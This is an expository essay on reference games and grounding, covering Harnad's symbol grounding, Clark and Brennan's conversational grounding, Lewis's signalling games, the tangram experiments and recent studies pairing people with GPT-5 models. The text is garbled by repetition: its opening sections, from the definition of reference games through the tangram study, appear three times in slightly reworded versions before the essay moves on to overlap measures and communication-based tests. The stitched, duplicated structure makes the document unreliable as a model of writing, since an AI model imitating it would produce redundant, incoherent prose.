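# Communication Between People and AI Agents as a Test of Shared Understanding

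## Reference games and the two meanings of grounding

A reference game is a cooperative task for two players. The speaker knows which of several objects is the target and sends a message. The listener uses the message to pick an object. Psychologists have run such games with pairs of people since the 1960s. More recently, researchers have given one of the roles to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text.

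In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) paired people with GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model when they chose it. The objects were pictures of baskets, which have no common English names to distinguish them. In one pair, the person was the speaker and first described a basket that looked like a rabbit as the other rabbit basket, the one looking into the camera. The model said it had chosen one and asked whether the basket had two little feet and a pink nose, and the person typed yes. The pair then went through the same baskets three more times, in a new order each time. By the fourth round, the person had adopted the model's mention of feet and wrote "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 confirmed the basket and added back "red eyes", which the person had used earlier but had since dropped.

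Reference games let an experimenter observe whether two players have come to mean the same thing by a description such as "the rabbit with feet". If the players start without an agreed name for an object and settle on a description that reliably lets both of them identify it, they have at least coordinated on what the description refers to. It is harder to tell how much more they share, and the word most often used for this, "grounding", has two meanings that come from separate literatures.

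### Symbols and things, speakers and listeners

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could have a meaning of their own. A classical computer program manipulates tokens according to rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the tokens as being about horses, but then the meaning comes from the people, as it does with the words in a book. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads to more characters, whose entries lead to still more. Cryptologists do manage something similar with dead languages, but they already have a first language and knowledge of the world to draw on.

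Harnad's proposed solution starts below the level of symbols. A viewer who sees two horses forms what Harnad calls iconic representations, analogue copies of the shapes that the horses cast on the retina. These are enough for judging whether two animals look alike, but not for recognising a horse as a horse, because the possible shapes are endless and blend into those of mules and donkeys. Recognition requires a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that separate horses from whatever one might confuse with them. The name "horse" attaches to this categorical representation. Other names can then be learned by combining known ones, so someone who can already pick out horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. Symbol grounding is the connection, built up in some way like this, between a symbol and the things in the world it stands for. Harnad has since accepted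 that a system might have symbol grounding and still lack conscious understanding.

In the other meaning, grounding is the process by which partners in a conversation seek and give evidence that they have understood each other. It produces common ground, which is what the partners mutually take each other to know and assume. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give the example of a man who asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She answers "have a car?", he says yes, and she then tells him no. On their account, the man had uttered a question but had not succeeded in asking it until she understood him. A contribution to a conversation needs a presentation, in which one partner puts forward an utterance, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. The evidence can be an "uh huh", a next turn that fits, or unbroken attention.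 The partners continue until they mutually believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. Air traffic controllers, for example, need more certainty than people chatting in a queue.

A system could have either kind of grounding without the other. A camera that has learned to tell horses from donkeys and prints the right word under each picture has modest symbol grounding, but no conversational grounding, because it has no partner to check anything with. Conversely, an automated telephone line could carry out an exchange that Clark and Brennan quote, in which one speaker reads out a book's identification number, the other repeats it, the first confirms it and the second says thanks. It could complete every step, and ask again when the sound was unclear, with nothing in it that connected the number to a book. A sceptic can reply that the telephone line reproduces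 only the outward part of the process, since Clark and Brennan's definition requires mutual belief. But the outward part is also what experimenters observe in people.

Reference games involve both kinds of grounding. The listener has to connect words to a picture, and a pair that wants to use a short description has to build up evidence that it works. When the listener picks the wrong basket, either process may have failed, and the score alone is not enough to determine which. The symbol grounding is also narrower than Harnad's, since the objects are usually images on a screen that nobody can handle or walk around.

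### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis had already described a minimal version of the coordination problem, the signalling game, in *Convention* (1969). The world is in one of several states, and only the speaker can see which. The speaker sends one of several signals, none of which has a meaning in advance, and the listener sees the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one act that suits it. If the listener chooses that act, both players receive the same payoff. Otherwise both get nothing, so neither has any reason to mislead the other.

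In a signaling game with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, a speaker strategy assigns a signal to each state and a listener strategy assigns an act to each signal. Each player has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible strategies, which makes 27 × 27 = 729 combinations. For communication to be perfect, the speaker has to use a different signal for each state. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to do that, and for each one, exactly one listener strategy matches every signal to the right act. So only 6 of the 729 combinations, less than 1%, give perfect communication. All six work equally well, and no signal is naturally suited to a particular state, so the players can only give the signals these meanings by coordinating.

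If the speaker and listener choose their one-to-one strategies separately, with six available to each, there are 36 possible combinations. In six of these, the listener gets every state right. In 18, the listener gets one state out of three right, which is no better than guessing, and in the remaining 12 the listener is always wrong. A listener can therefore interpret signals with complete consistency and still score zero. A signal's meaning in this game depends on how the two strategies fit together.

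Players can also get stuck with signals that only partly work. Suppose the speaker uses one signal for two of the states and another for the third. The listener's best reply is right two times out of three, and neither player can then improve the result by changing strategy alone. *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015) reports experiments in which people played such signalling games. Small groups quickly developed conventions for what the signals meant, but were less likely to do so when there were more than two states or when some states came up more often than others. The second result makes sense because, if one state comes up nine times in ten, a listener who ignores the signals and always performs the act matching that state is already right 90% of the time.

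### How people settle on a description

People who describe an odd shape to each other have an easier task than Lewis's players, because their words already have meanings and the listener can usually reply. They still have to choose among descriptions that would all work. The standard evidence on how they choose is an experiment reported in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986).

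Eight pairs of Stanford students worked at tables, with an opaque screen between the two partners. Partners had identical sets of 12 cards showing tangrams, figures made by rearranging seven simple shapes. The speaker's cards were in a target order, and the listener had to arrange the other set to match. They could talk as much as they liked. After each trial, the experimenters told them about any mismatches and shuffled both sets. Each pair completed six trials in about 25 minutes. Listeners misplaced only 2% of the figures.

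Over those 25 minutes, the average number of words speakers used per figure fell from 41 on the first trial to 8 on the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One speaker first described a figure as a person who was ice skating "except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second trial the speaker called it "the person ice skating that has two arms", with a rising tone as if to ask whether that was enough, and by the sixth it was "the ice skater". Other pairs saw the same figure as a ballerina, or as a person leaning left with a tail. The choice was arbitrary in something like Lewis's sense, although English made some options easier to think of than others.

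Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested whether descriptions shortened simply because fewer figures remained as a trial went on, so the listener needed less information to find the next one. On the first trial, descriptions shortened by 4.6 words with each position in the sequence; on the sixth, by only 0.4. Elimination cannot account for this difference, because it removes as many candidates on the last trial as on the first. Descriptions that the pair had already accepted, however, would stay much the same wherever the figure came up. I would not rely on this comparison alone, since an eight-word description may leave little room for further shortening.

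## Reference games and the two meanings of grounding

A reference game is a cooperative task for two players. The speaker knows which of several objects is the target and sends a message, which the listener uses to try to pick the target. Psychologists have run such games with pairs of people since the 1960s. More recently, researchers have given one of the roles to a vision-language model, a model that takes images and text as input and produces text.

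Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, paired people with GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model when they chose it. The objects were pictures of baskets that have no common English names to distinguish them. In one pair, the person was the speaker and first described a rabbit-like basket as the other rabbit basket, the one looking into the camera. The model said it had chosen a basket and asked whether it had two little feet and a pink nose, and the person typed yes. The pair then went through the same baskets three more times, in a new order each time. By the fourth round, the person had adopted the model's mention of feet and wrote "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 confirmed the basket and added back the words "red eyes", which the person had used earlier but had since dropped.

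Reference games let an experimenter observe whether two players have come to mean the same thing by a description such as "the rabbit with feet". If the players start without an agreed name for an object and arrive at a description that reliably leads both of them to it, they have at least coordinated on what the description refers to. It is harder to tell how much more they share. Researchers often discuss this question under the name "grounding", a word with two meanings that come from separate literatures.

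### Symbols and things, speakers and listeners

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, how the symbols in a machine could have a meaning of their own. A classical computer program manipulates symbols according to rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the symbols as being about horses, but then the meaning comes from the people, as it does with the words in a book. Harnad compares this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more characters. Cryptologists can decipher ancient languages in a similar way, but only because they already have a first language and knowledge of the world.

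Harnad's proposed solution starts below the level of symbols. A viewer who sees two horses forms what he calls iconic representations, analogue copies of the shapes that the horses cast on the retina. These let the viewer judge whether the two animals look alike, but they are not enough to recognise a horse as a horse, because the possible shapes are endless and blend into those of mules and donkeys. Recognition requires a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that distinguish horses from animals or objects that might be confused with them. The name "horse" attaches to this categorical representation. Names can then be combined to teach new ones, so someone who can already pick out horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. Symbol grounding is the connection, built up in this or a similar way, between a symbol and the things in the world it stands for. Harnad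 has since accepted that a system might have symbol grounding and still lack conscious understanding.

The other meaning, conversational grounding, is the process in which partners in a conversation seek and give evidence that they have understood each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give the example of a man who asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and tells him no only after he says yes. On their account, the man had uttered a question at the start but had not yet succeeded in asking it. A contribution to a conversation needs a presentation, in which one partner puts forward an utterance, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. That evidence can be an "uh huh", a next turn that fits, or unbroken attention. The partners continue until they mutually believe that the listener has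 understood well enough for their current purpose. Some purposes require more certainty than others. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, air traffic controllers need more than people chatting in a checkout line. Conversational grounding produces common ground, which is what the partners mutually take each other to know and assume.

A system could have either kind of grounding without the other. A camera system that has learned to tell horses from donkeys and prints the right word under each picture has modest symbol grounding, but no conversational grounding, because it has no partner to check anything with. An exchange that Clark and Brennan quote can illustrate the reverse case. One speaker reads out a book's identification number, the other repeats it, the first confirms it and the second says thanks. An automated telephone line could go through all these steps, and ask again when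 the line crackled, without anything in it connecting the number to a book. Clark and Brennan's definition requires mutual belief, so a sceptic can reply that the telephone line reproduces only the outward part of the process, but that is also the part experimenters observe in people.

Reference games involve both kinds of grounding. The listener has to connect words to a picture, and a pair that wants to use a short description has to build up evidence that it works. When the listener picks the wrong basket, either kind of grounding may have failed, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which. The symbol grounding is also narrower than Harnad's, since the objects are usually images that nobody can handle or walk around.

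### Lewis's signalling game

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis had already reduced the coordination problem to a simple signalling game. The world is in one of several states, and only the speaker can see which. The speaker sends one of several signals, which have no meaning in advance. The listener sees the signal and chooses an act. If the listener chooses the one act that suits the state, both players receive the same payoff. Otherwise both get nothing, so neither has any reason to mislead the other.

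Consider a game with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, where each state has a different correct act. A speaker strategy assigns a signal to each state, and a listener strategy assigns an act to each signal. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strategies for each player, and so 27 × 27 = 729 combinations. Perfect communication requires the speaker to use a different signal for each state, which can be done in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. For each of these, exactly one listener strategy picks the correct act for every signal, so only 6 of the 729 combinations, less than 1%, communicate perfectly. All six work equally well. Nothing about the first signal suits it to the first state, so it can mean that state only if the players coordinate.

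Suppose the speaker and listener each choose a one-to-one strategy without consulting the other. Each has six to choose from, which gives 36 combinations. The listener gets all three states right in 6 of these, one state right in 18, which is no better than guessing, and none right in the remaining 12. A listener can therefore interpret signals with complete consistency and still be wrong every time. What a signal means in this game depends on how the two strategies fit together.

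Players can also settle on signals that only partly work. Suppose the speaker uses one signal for two of the three states and picks at random between the other two signals for the third. The listener's best reply is right two times out of three, and neither player can improve the result by changing strategy alone. *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015) reports experiments in which people played signalling games. Small groups quickly developed conventions about what the signals meant, but were less likely to do so when there were more than two states or when some states came up more often than others. Uneven odds may hurt because a listener can do well without using the signals. If one state comes up nine times in ten, a listener who always performs the act that matches it is right 90% of the time.

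### How people settle on a description

People who describe an odd shape to each other have an easier task than Lewis's players, because their words already have meanings and the listener can usually reply. They still have to choose among descriptions that would all work. The classic evidence on how they choose is an experiment in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986).

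Eight pairs of Stanford students took part, sitting at tables with an opaque screen between the two partners. Each student had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, which are figures made by arranging seven simple shapes. The speaker's cards lay in a target order, and the listener had to put the other set into that order. They could talk as much as they needed. After each trial, the experimenters told them about any mismatches and shuffled both sets. Each pair did six trials in about 25 minutes, and the error rate was only 2%.

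Over those 25 minutes, speakers went from using an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial to 8 on the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One speaker first described a figure as a person who was ice skating, except with two arms sticking out in front. On the second trial the speaker called it the person ice skating that has two arms, in a questioning tone, and by the sixth called it "the ice skater". Other descriptions of the same figure included a ballerina and a person leaning left with a tail. The choice among them was arbitrary in something like Lewis's sense, although English made some descriptions easier to come up with than others.

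Descriptions might also get shorter because fewer figures remain as a trial goes on, so the listener needs less information to find the next one. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs checked this by comparing word counts within trials. On the first trial, descriptions shortened by 4.6 words with each position in the sequence; on the sixth, they shortened by only 0.4. Elimination removes as many candidates on the last trial as on the first, so it cannot explain the difference. A description that the pair had already accepted, however, would stay much the same wherever the figure came up. This comparison is not conclusive, since an eight-word description cannot get much shorter, but an older result also suggests that the listener's acceptance matters. In 1964, Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer found that speakers shortened their descriptions over repeated use only if their listeners could speak in return.

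Listeners helped work out the descriptions. In the simplest pattern, the speaker identifies a figure and the listener says okay. Only 18% of placements followed this pattern on the first trial, but 84% did by the sixth. In the other cases, one of the partners had to repair or extend the description, or the listener offered a different one. For example, one speaker described a figure as a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The listener asked if this was the guy pointing to the left, and the speaker used the listener's description on the next trial.

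Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain these patterns by a principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that partners try to minimise their combined work from the start of a reference until they have mutually accepted it. Speakers often knowingly offer descriptions that might fail, because a perfect description can take more work than a rough one plus a correction. The speaker may be short of time, or the full description may be too complicated to take in at once. Often the speaker does not know what the listener will accept, and trying something out is the easiest way to learn. Earlier theories do not explain this behaviour, because they assumed that only the speaker tried to save effort, by finding the shortest phrase that would single out the object.

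The shortened descriptions that partners develop are specific to that pair. In *From Partners to Populations*, Hawkins, Franke and colleagues give the example of "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand", which can shrink to "martini" within three to six repetitions. They note that people who missed the earlier rounds often cannot understand such short forms. They also describe a study in which Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) replaced the listener with a newcomer after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again with the new partner.

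In *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation* (1996), Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark studied the same effect with ordinary objects. When the cards showed several shoes, a speaker needed a specific word such as "loafer". When a later set contained only one shoe, speakers tended to keep saying "loafer", even though "shoe" would have been enough. They did this more with the same partner than with a new one. Brennan and Clark concluded that the partners had formed a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement within one pair about how to describe an object. Habit could explain why a speaker keeps using a word, but it less easily explains why the speaker drops it when the partner changes. Psychologists still disagree about how much of this behaviour depends on keeping track of what a partner knows, and how much comes from simpler mechanisms such as priming.

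Unlike a pact, such as calling a particular tangram "martini", a convention links a form to a meaning across a whole community, as with the English word "shoe". Some researchers, including Hawkins and colleagues, call pacts "ad hoc conventions".

### Success, effort and overlap

Experiments with models have adopted the human design and three of its measures. The first is communicative success, the share of rounds in which the listener picks the intended object. This score has to be compared with the chance rate. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), Jones, Lombardi and colleagues had people play with GPT-5 in October 2025, using a grid of ten tangrams, and these human-AI pairs began at 54% correct. A listener who guessed would have scored 10%, so the pairs were communicating something. With two candidates instead of ten, 54% would be barely above chance. Listeners can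 also raise their score by elimination. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs gave both players the same 12 figures, so the last one could be placed without any description. Zeng and colleagues prevented this by adding extra baskets to the listener's set.

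## Reference games and the two meanings of grounding

A reference game is a cooperative task for two players. The speaker knows which of several objects is the target and sends a message, which the listener uses to pick an object. Psychologists have run such games with pairs of people since the 1960s. More recently, researchers have given one of the roles to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text.

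Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, paired people with GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model when they chose it. The people and the model had to identify pictures of baskets that have no common English names to tell them apart. In one pair, the person first described a rabbit-shaped basket as the other rabbit basket, the one looking into the camera. The model chose a basket and asked whether the right one had two little feet and a pink nose. The person typed yes. The pair then went through the same baskets three more times, in a new order each time. By the fourth round, the person had adopted the model's mention of feet and wrote "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 confirmed the basket and added "red eyes", a detail the person had used earlier but had since dropped.

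Reference games let an experimenter observe whether two players have come to mean the same thing by a description such as "the rabbit with feet". If the players start without an agreed name for an object and arrive at a description that reliably leads both of them to it, they have at least coordinated on what the description refers to. It is harder to tell how much more they share. Researchers often discuss this question under the name "grounding", a word with two meanings that come from separate literatures.

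### Symbols and things, speakers and listeners

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could have a meaning of their own. A classical computer program manipulates symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the symbols as being about horses, but that meaning comes from the people, as it does with the words in a book. Harnad compares this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more characters. Cryptologists have done something similar with ancient languages, but they already had a first language and knowledge of the world.

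Harnad's solution starts below the level of symbols. A viewer who sees two horses forms what Harnad calls iconic representations, analogue copies of the shapes that the horses cast on the retina. These are enough for judging whether two animals look alike, but not for recognising a horse as a horse, because the possible shapes are endless and blend into those of mules and donkeys. For that the viewer needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that separate horses from things they might be confused with. The name "horse" attaches to this categorical representation. Someone who can already pick out horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from a description that combines the two. Symbol grounding is the connection, built up in this or a similar way, between a symbol and the things in the world it stands for. Harnad has since accepted that a system might have symbol grounding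 and still lack conscious understanding.

The other meaning, conversational grounding, is the process by which two people seek and give evidence that they have understood each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give the example of a man who asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She answers "have a car?", he says yes, and then she tells him no. On their account, the man had uttered a question at the start but had not yet succeeded in asking it. A contribution to a conversation needs a presentation, in which one partner says something, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. The evidence can be an "uh huh", a next turn that fits, or unbroken attention. The partners continue until they mutually believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. That standard varies. In an example from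 Zeng and colleagues, air traffic controllers need more certainty than people chatting in a checkout line. Conversational grounding produces common ground, which is what the partners mutually take each other to know and assume.

A system could have either kind of grounding without the other. A camera system that has learned to tell horses from donkeys and prints the right word under each picture would have a modest sort of symbol grounding, but no conversational grounding, because it has no partner to check anything with. An automated telephone line could be the reverse case. Clark and Brennan quote an exchange in which one speaker reads out the identification number of a book, the other repeats it, the first confirms it and the second says thanks. The telephone line could go through all these steps, and ask again when the connection crackled, with nothing in it that connected the number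 to a book. Clark and Brennan's definition requires mutual belief, so a sceptic can reply that the telephone line reproduces only the outward part of the process, though the outward part is also what experimenters observe in people.

Reference games involve both kinds of grounding. The listener has to connect words to a picture, and a pair that wants to get by with a short description has to build up evidence that it works. When the listener picks the wrong basket, either process may have failed, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which. The symbol grounding is also narrower than Harnad's, because the objects are usually images that nobody can handle or walk around.

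### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), had already reduced the coordination problem to its simplest form. In a signalling game, the world is in one of several states, and only the speaker can see which. The speaker sends one of several signals, none of which has a meaning in advance. The listener sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one act that suits it. If the listener chooses that act, both players receive the same payoff. Otherwise both get nothing, so neither has any reason to mislead the other.

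In a game with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, a speaker's strategy assigns a signal to each state, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible strategies. A listener's strategy assigns an act to each signal, which gives another 27, and 27 × 27 = 729 combinations. Communication can be perfect only if the speaker uses a different signal for each state, which can be done in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. For each of these, exactly one listener strategy produces the right act in every state. So only 6 of the 729 combinations, less than 1%, communicate perfectly. All six work equally well. Nothing about the first signal suits it to the first state, so the players can only make it mean that state by coordinating.

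Suppose each player chooses a one-to-one code without consulting the other. The speaker has six possible strategies and the listener has six, which gives 36 combinations. In six of these, the listener gets all three states right. In 18, the listener gets one state right, which is no better than guessing, and in the remaining 12 the listener gets none right. A listener can therefore interpret signals with complete consistency and still score zero, because what a signal means in this game depends on how the two strategies fit together.

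Players can also get stuck with signals that only partly work. Suppose the speaker uses one signal for two of the states and picks at random between the other two signals for the third. The listener's best reply is right two times out of three, and neither player can then improve the result by changing strategy alone. *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015) reports experiments in which people played signalling games. Small groups quickly developed conventions about what the signals meant, but were less likely to do so when there were more than two states or when some states came up more often than others. Uneven odds might hurt because they let a listener do well without using the signals. If one state comes up 90% of the time, a listener who always performs the act that matches it is right 90% of the time.

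### How people settle on a description

People who describe an odd shape to each other have an easier task than Lewis's players, because their words already have meanings and the listener can usually reply. They still have to choose among descriptions that would all work. The classic evidence on how they choose is an experiment by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), reported in *Referring as a collaborative process*.

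Eight pairs of Stanford students took part. Partners sat at tables with an opaque screen between them, and each had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, figures made by arranging seven simple shapes. The speaker's cards lay in a target order, and the listener had to put their own cards in that order. They could talk as much as they needed. After each trial, the experimenters told them about any mismatches and shuffled both sets. Each pair did six trials in about 25 minutes, and the error rate was only 2%.

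Over those 25 minutes, speakers went from an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial to 8 on the sixth, and from 3.7 turns per figure to about one. One speaker first described a figure as a person who was ice skating, except with two arms sticking out in front. On the second trial the speaker called it the person ice skating that has two arms, in a questioning tone, and by the sixth called it "the ice skater". Other descriptions of the same figure included a ballerina and a person leaning left with a tail. The choice of description was arbitrary in something like Lewis's sense, although English made some descriptions easier to think of than others.

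Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used word counts to test whether descriptions got shorter only because fewer figures remained as a trial went on, so that the listener needed less information to find the next one. On the first trial, descriptions shortened by 4.6 words with each position in the sequence, but on the sixth they shortened by only 0.4. Elimination cannot explain this difference, because it removes as many candidates on the last trial as on the first. Reuse of accepted descriptions could explain it, because a description that the pair had already accepted would stay much the same wherever the figure came up. The comparison is not conclusive, since an eight-word description cannot get much shorter. But Krauss and Weinheimer had found in 1964 that speakers shortened their descriptions over repeated use only if their listeners could speak in return, which also suggests that the listener's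 acceptance matters.

Listeners helped work out the descriptions. On the first trial, 18% of placements followed the simplest pattern, in which the speaker identifies a figure and the listener says okay; by the sixth trial, 84% did. In the other cases, the partners typically repaired or extended the description, or the listener offered a different one. One speaker described a figure as a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The listener asked if this was the guy pointing to the left, and on the next trial the speaker called it that.

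Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain these patterns by a principle of least collaborative effort: partners try to minimise their combined work, from the start of a reference until they have mutually accepted it. Speakers knowingly offer descriptions that might fail because a perfect description can take more effort than a rough one plus a correction. The speaker may be short of time, or the full description may be too complicated to take in at once. The speaker may also not know what the listener will accept, and trying a description is the easiest way to find out. Speakers would not knowingly take these risks if, as earlier theories held, only the speaker economised, by finding the shortest phrase that would single out the object.

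Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, in *From Partners to Populations*, note that people who missed the earlier rounds of a reference game often cannot understand the short descriptions that partners develop. For example, "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" can shrink to "martini" within a few repetitions. They also describe an experiment in which Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) replaced the listener with a newcomer after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again with the new partner.

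Brennan and Clark, in *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation* (1996), studied the same effect with ordinary objects. When the cards showed several shoes, speakers had to use a specific word such as "loafer". When a later set contained only one shoe, "shoe" would have been enough, but speakers tended to keep saying "loafer". They did this more with the partner they had been talking to than with a new one. Brennan and Clark concluded that the partners had formed a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement within one pair about how to describe an object. Habit could explain why a speaker keeps using a word, but it explains less well why the speaker drops the word when the partner changes. Psychologists still disagree about how much of this behaviour requires people to keep track of what a partner knows, and how much comes from simpler mechanisms such as priming.

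A pact, such as "martini" for one particular figure, differs from a convention, such as the English word "shoe", which links a form to a meaning across a whole community. Some researchers, including Hawkins and colleagues, call pacts "ad hoc conventions".

### Success, effort and overlap

Experiments with models have adopted the design of the human experiments, along with three measures. One is communicative success, the share of rounds in which the listener picks the intended object, which means little without the chance rate. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had people play with GPT-5 in October 2025, using a grid of ten tangrams. These human-AI pairs began at 54% correct. Guessing would have scored 10%, so the pairs were communicating something. With only two candidates, 54% would be barely above chance. Listeners can also pick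 correctly by elimination. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs gave both players the same 12 figures, so the listener could place the last one without a description. Zeng and colleagues added extra baskets to the listener's set to prevent this.

Researchers usually measure effort by counting words and turns. When effort falls while success holds steady or rises, they usually take it as a sign that a pair is drawing on common ground. This sign is harder to interpret for models, because the principle of least collaborative effort assumes that talking takes effort the speaker wants to save. As Jones and colleagues point out, a language model has no natural pressure to be brief. In their study, pairs of GPT-5 players reached 99% success while their messages went from 58 words to 56. A model that keeps sending long messages may have failed to notice what its partner already knows, or it may have had no reason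 to save words.

Lexical overlap is the share of words in a description that the pair already used for the same object in the previous round. (Invented signals have no familiar words to compare, and researchers often use topographic similarity there, the correlation between how far apart meanings are and how far apart their signals are.) Zeng and colleagues count content words only, leaving out words like "the" and "of", and divide the number of repeated words by the length of the current description. One of their human pairs settled on "scary rodent" for a basket. Suppose the description had been "scary rodent basket ears" in one round and "scary rodent" in the next. Both words of the second description occurred in the first, so the overlap is 2/2 = 1.0, at half the length. Jones and colleagues use Jaccard similarity instead, which divides the number of shared words by the number of different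 words in the two descriptions taken together. The two formulas can disagree about the same pair of descriptions:

| Previous round | Current round | Length | Share of current words | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scary rodent basket ears | scary rodent | 4 → 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| scary rodent basket ears | scary rodent basket ears | 4 → 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| scary rodent | scary rodent basket ears | 2 → 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
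| scary rodent | frightening rat | 2 → 2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first formula, a pair that trims its description to the essentials scores the same as a pair that repeats it in full, but under the second it scores lower. Overlap therefore has to be read alongside length, and the overlap figures from the two studies are not directly comparable. Neither formula counts synonyms as overlap. Still, the choice of formula made less difference in the basket dialogues than the table might suggest. Across objects, the first measure correlated at 0.87 with Jaccard similarity and at 0.82 with a measure based on similarity of meaning.

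Two players' wording can overlap heavily even if neither adapts to the other. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs of models consistently shared wording in 95% to 100% of turns. The rate was just as high in model pseudo-pairs, which combine the turns of two players who never played together. In pairs of people, it rose from about 10% to more than 30% over thirty rounds, while in human pseudo-pairs it stayed near zero.

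## The case for testing understanding by communication

Some researchers want to use reference games, and other games that players can win only by communicating, to test whether a machine understands language. The usual alternative is a list of separate questions with stored answers. The argument for games has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People use language to coordinate with one another, so understanding a language means, at least in part, being able to use it that way.
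2. A correct answer to a separate question can come from patterns in the text that a model saw in training, so it is weak evidence of understanding.
3. A signal that two players invent, or a description that they agree on during a game, did not exist before they played, so neither player can have memorised it.
4. Therefore, success with such signals and descriptions is better evidence of understanding than a score on separate questions.

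The conclusion is only comparative, so success in a game could be better evidence than a test score and still fall well short of proof. The last step of the argument also has a gap, because premise 3 rules out only one way of succeeding without understanding, and there may be others.

### Where the premises come from

Premise 1 is older than language models. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises what the psychologist Herbert Clark, in a 1996 book, took to be the basic setting for language, in which people talk face to face, can attend to the same things, and are doing something together. Children learn their first language in this setting, before they can read or write.

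*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) names communication and learning as its two requirements for an intelligent machine. Communication is required because people have to be able to tell the machine what to do and understand what it produces. The paper proposes training the machine in a simulated world rather than on a fixed set of labelled examples. In that world, the machine would exchange messages with a scripted Teacher that sets tasks and gives rewards. This is still somewhat like using a list of questions, because the Teacher would hold a few expected responses for each task and reward only an exact match.

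A year later, Gauthier and Mordatch (2016), in *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, turned the idea into a definition, by which an agent understands language only when it can use language productively to achieve goals in its environment, such as reaching a place or moving an object. Language is then scored only by success or failure at the task. This is a stronger claim than premise 1 needs, since someone can follow a radio play without achieving anything. Premise 1 also leaves open how best to measure the ability. A written test can measure part of what a driver needs, even though the point of driving is to get about in traffic.

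Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016) took the step to invented signals in *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*. They had two neural networks play a reference game with two pictures. The speaker sent one symbol from a fixed vocabulary, and the listener picked a picture. The symbols had no meaning at the start, and the networks' only feedback was a reward when the listener picked correctly. Guessing would have succeeded half the time, but after about 16,000 training examples, the networks were communicating effectively.

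The networks also came close to solving the game with only two symbols, too few to name a hundred kinds of object. Lazaridou and colleagues found that the networks were instead comparing low-level values in the encoding of the images. Suppose one such value is 0.2 for a cat, 0.5 for a dog and 0.8 for a chair. The speaker sends symbol 1 when the target has the higher value and symbol 2 when it has the lower, so it sends 1 for the dog when the other image is the cat and 2 when it is the chair. The listener is right every time, although neither symbol means "dog". Premise 3 holds for this code, because it did not exist in advance, but the researchers described it as a kind of cheating that would be useless outside the game. With 100 symbols, the networks mostly used each one consistently.

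Kouwenhoven, Verhoef and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Grounded Shared Vocabularies Between Human and Machine*, proposed that people and machines should evolve a vocabulary together. Networks that communicate only with each other often develop codes that people cannot interpret, and networks that start from natural language tend to drift away from it. Under the proposal, people and machines would start with signals that have no agreed meaning and settle on meanings by playing signalling, reference and navigation games. The vocabulary would then spread through a community and pass to new learners. In experiments with people, this kind of transmission makes languages more regular. For example, when Kirby and colleagues (2008) taught an artificial language to one participant, then taught that participant's version to the next, and so on, the words became more systematic and easier to learn.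 Kouwenhoven and colleagues expected a similar process to produce a language that suits both people and machines, so they welcomed a little drift. The only precedent they knew of was Luc Steels's Talking Heads exhibition, where visitors and artificial agents both proposed new words.

The proposal was meant to make communication more natural, not to test understanding. But it is the clearest case for premise 3, because nobody can have already read a word that two players have just made up. English descriptions are a less clear case, because a model may well have read published descriptions of the standard tangrams, including "the ice skater".

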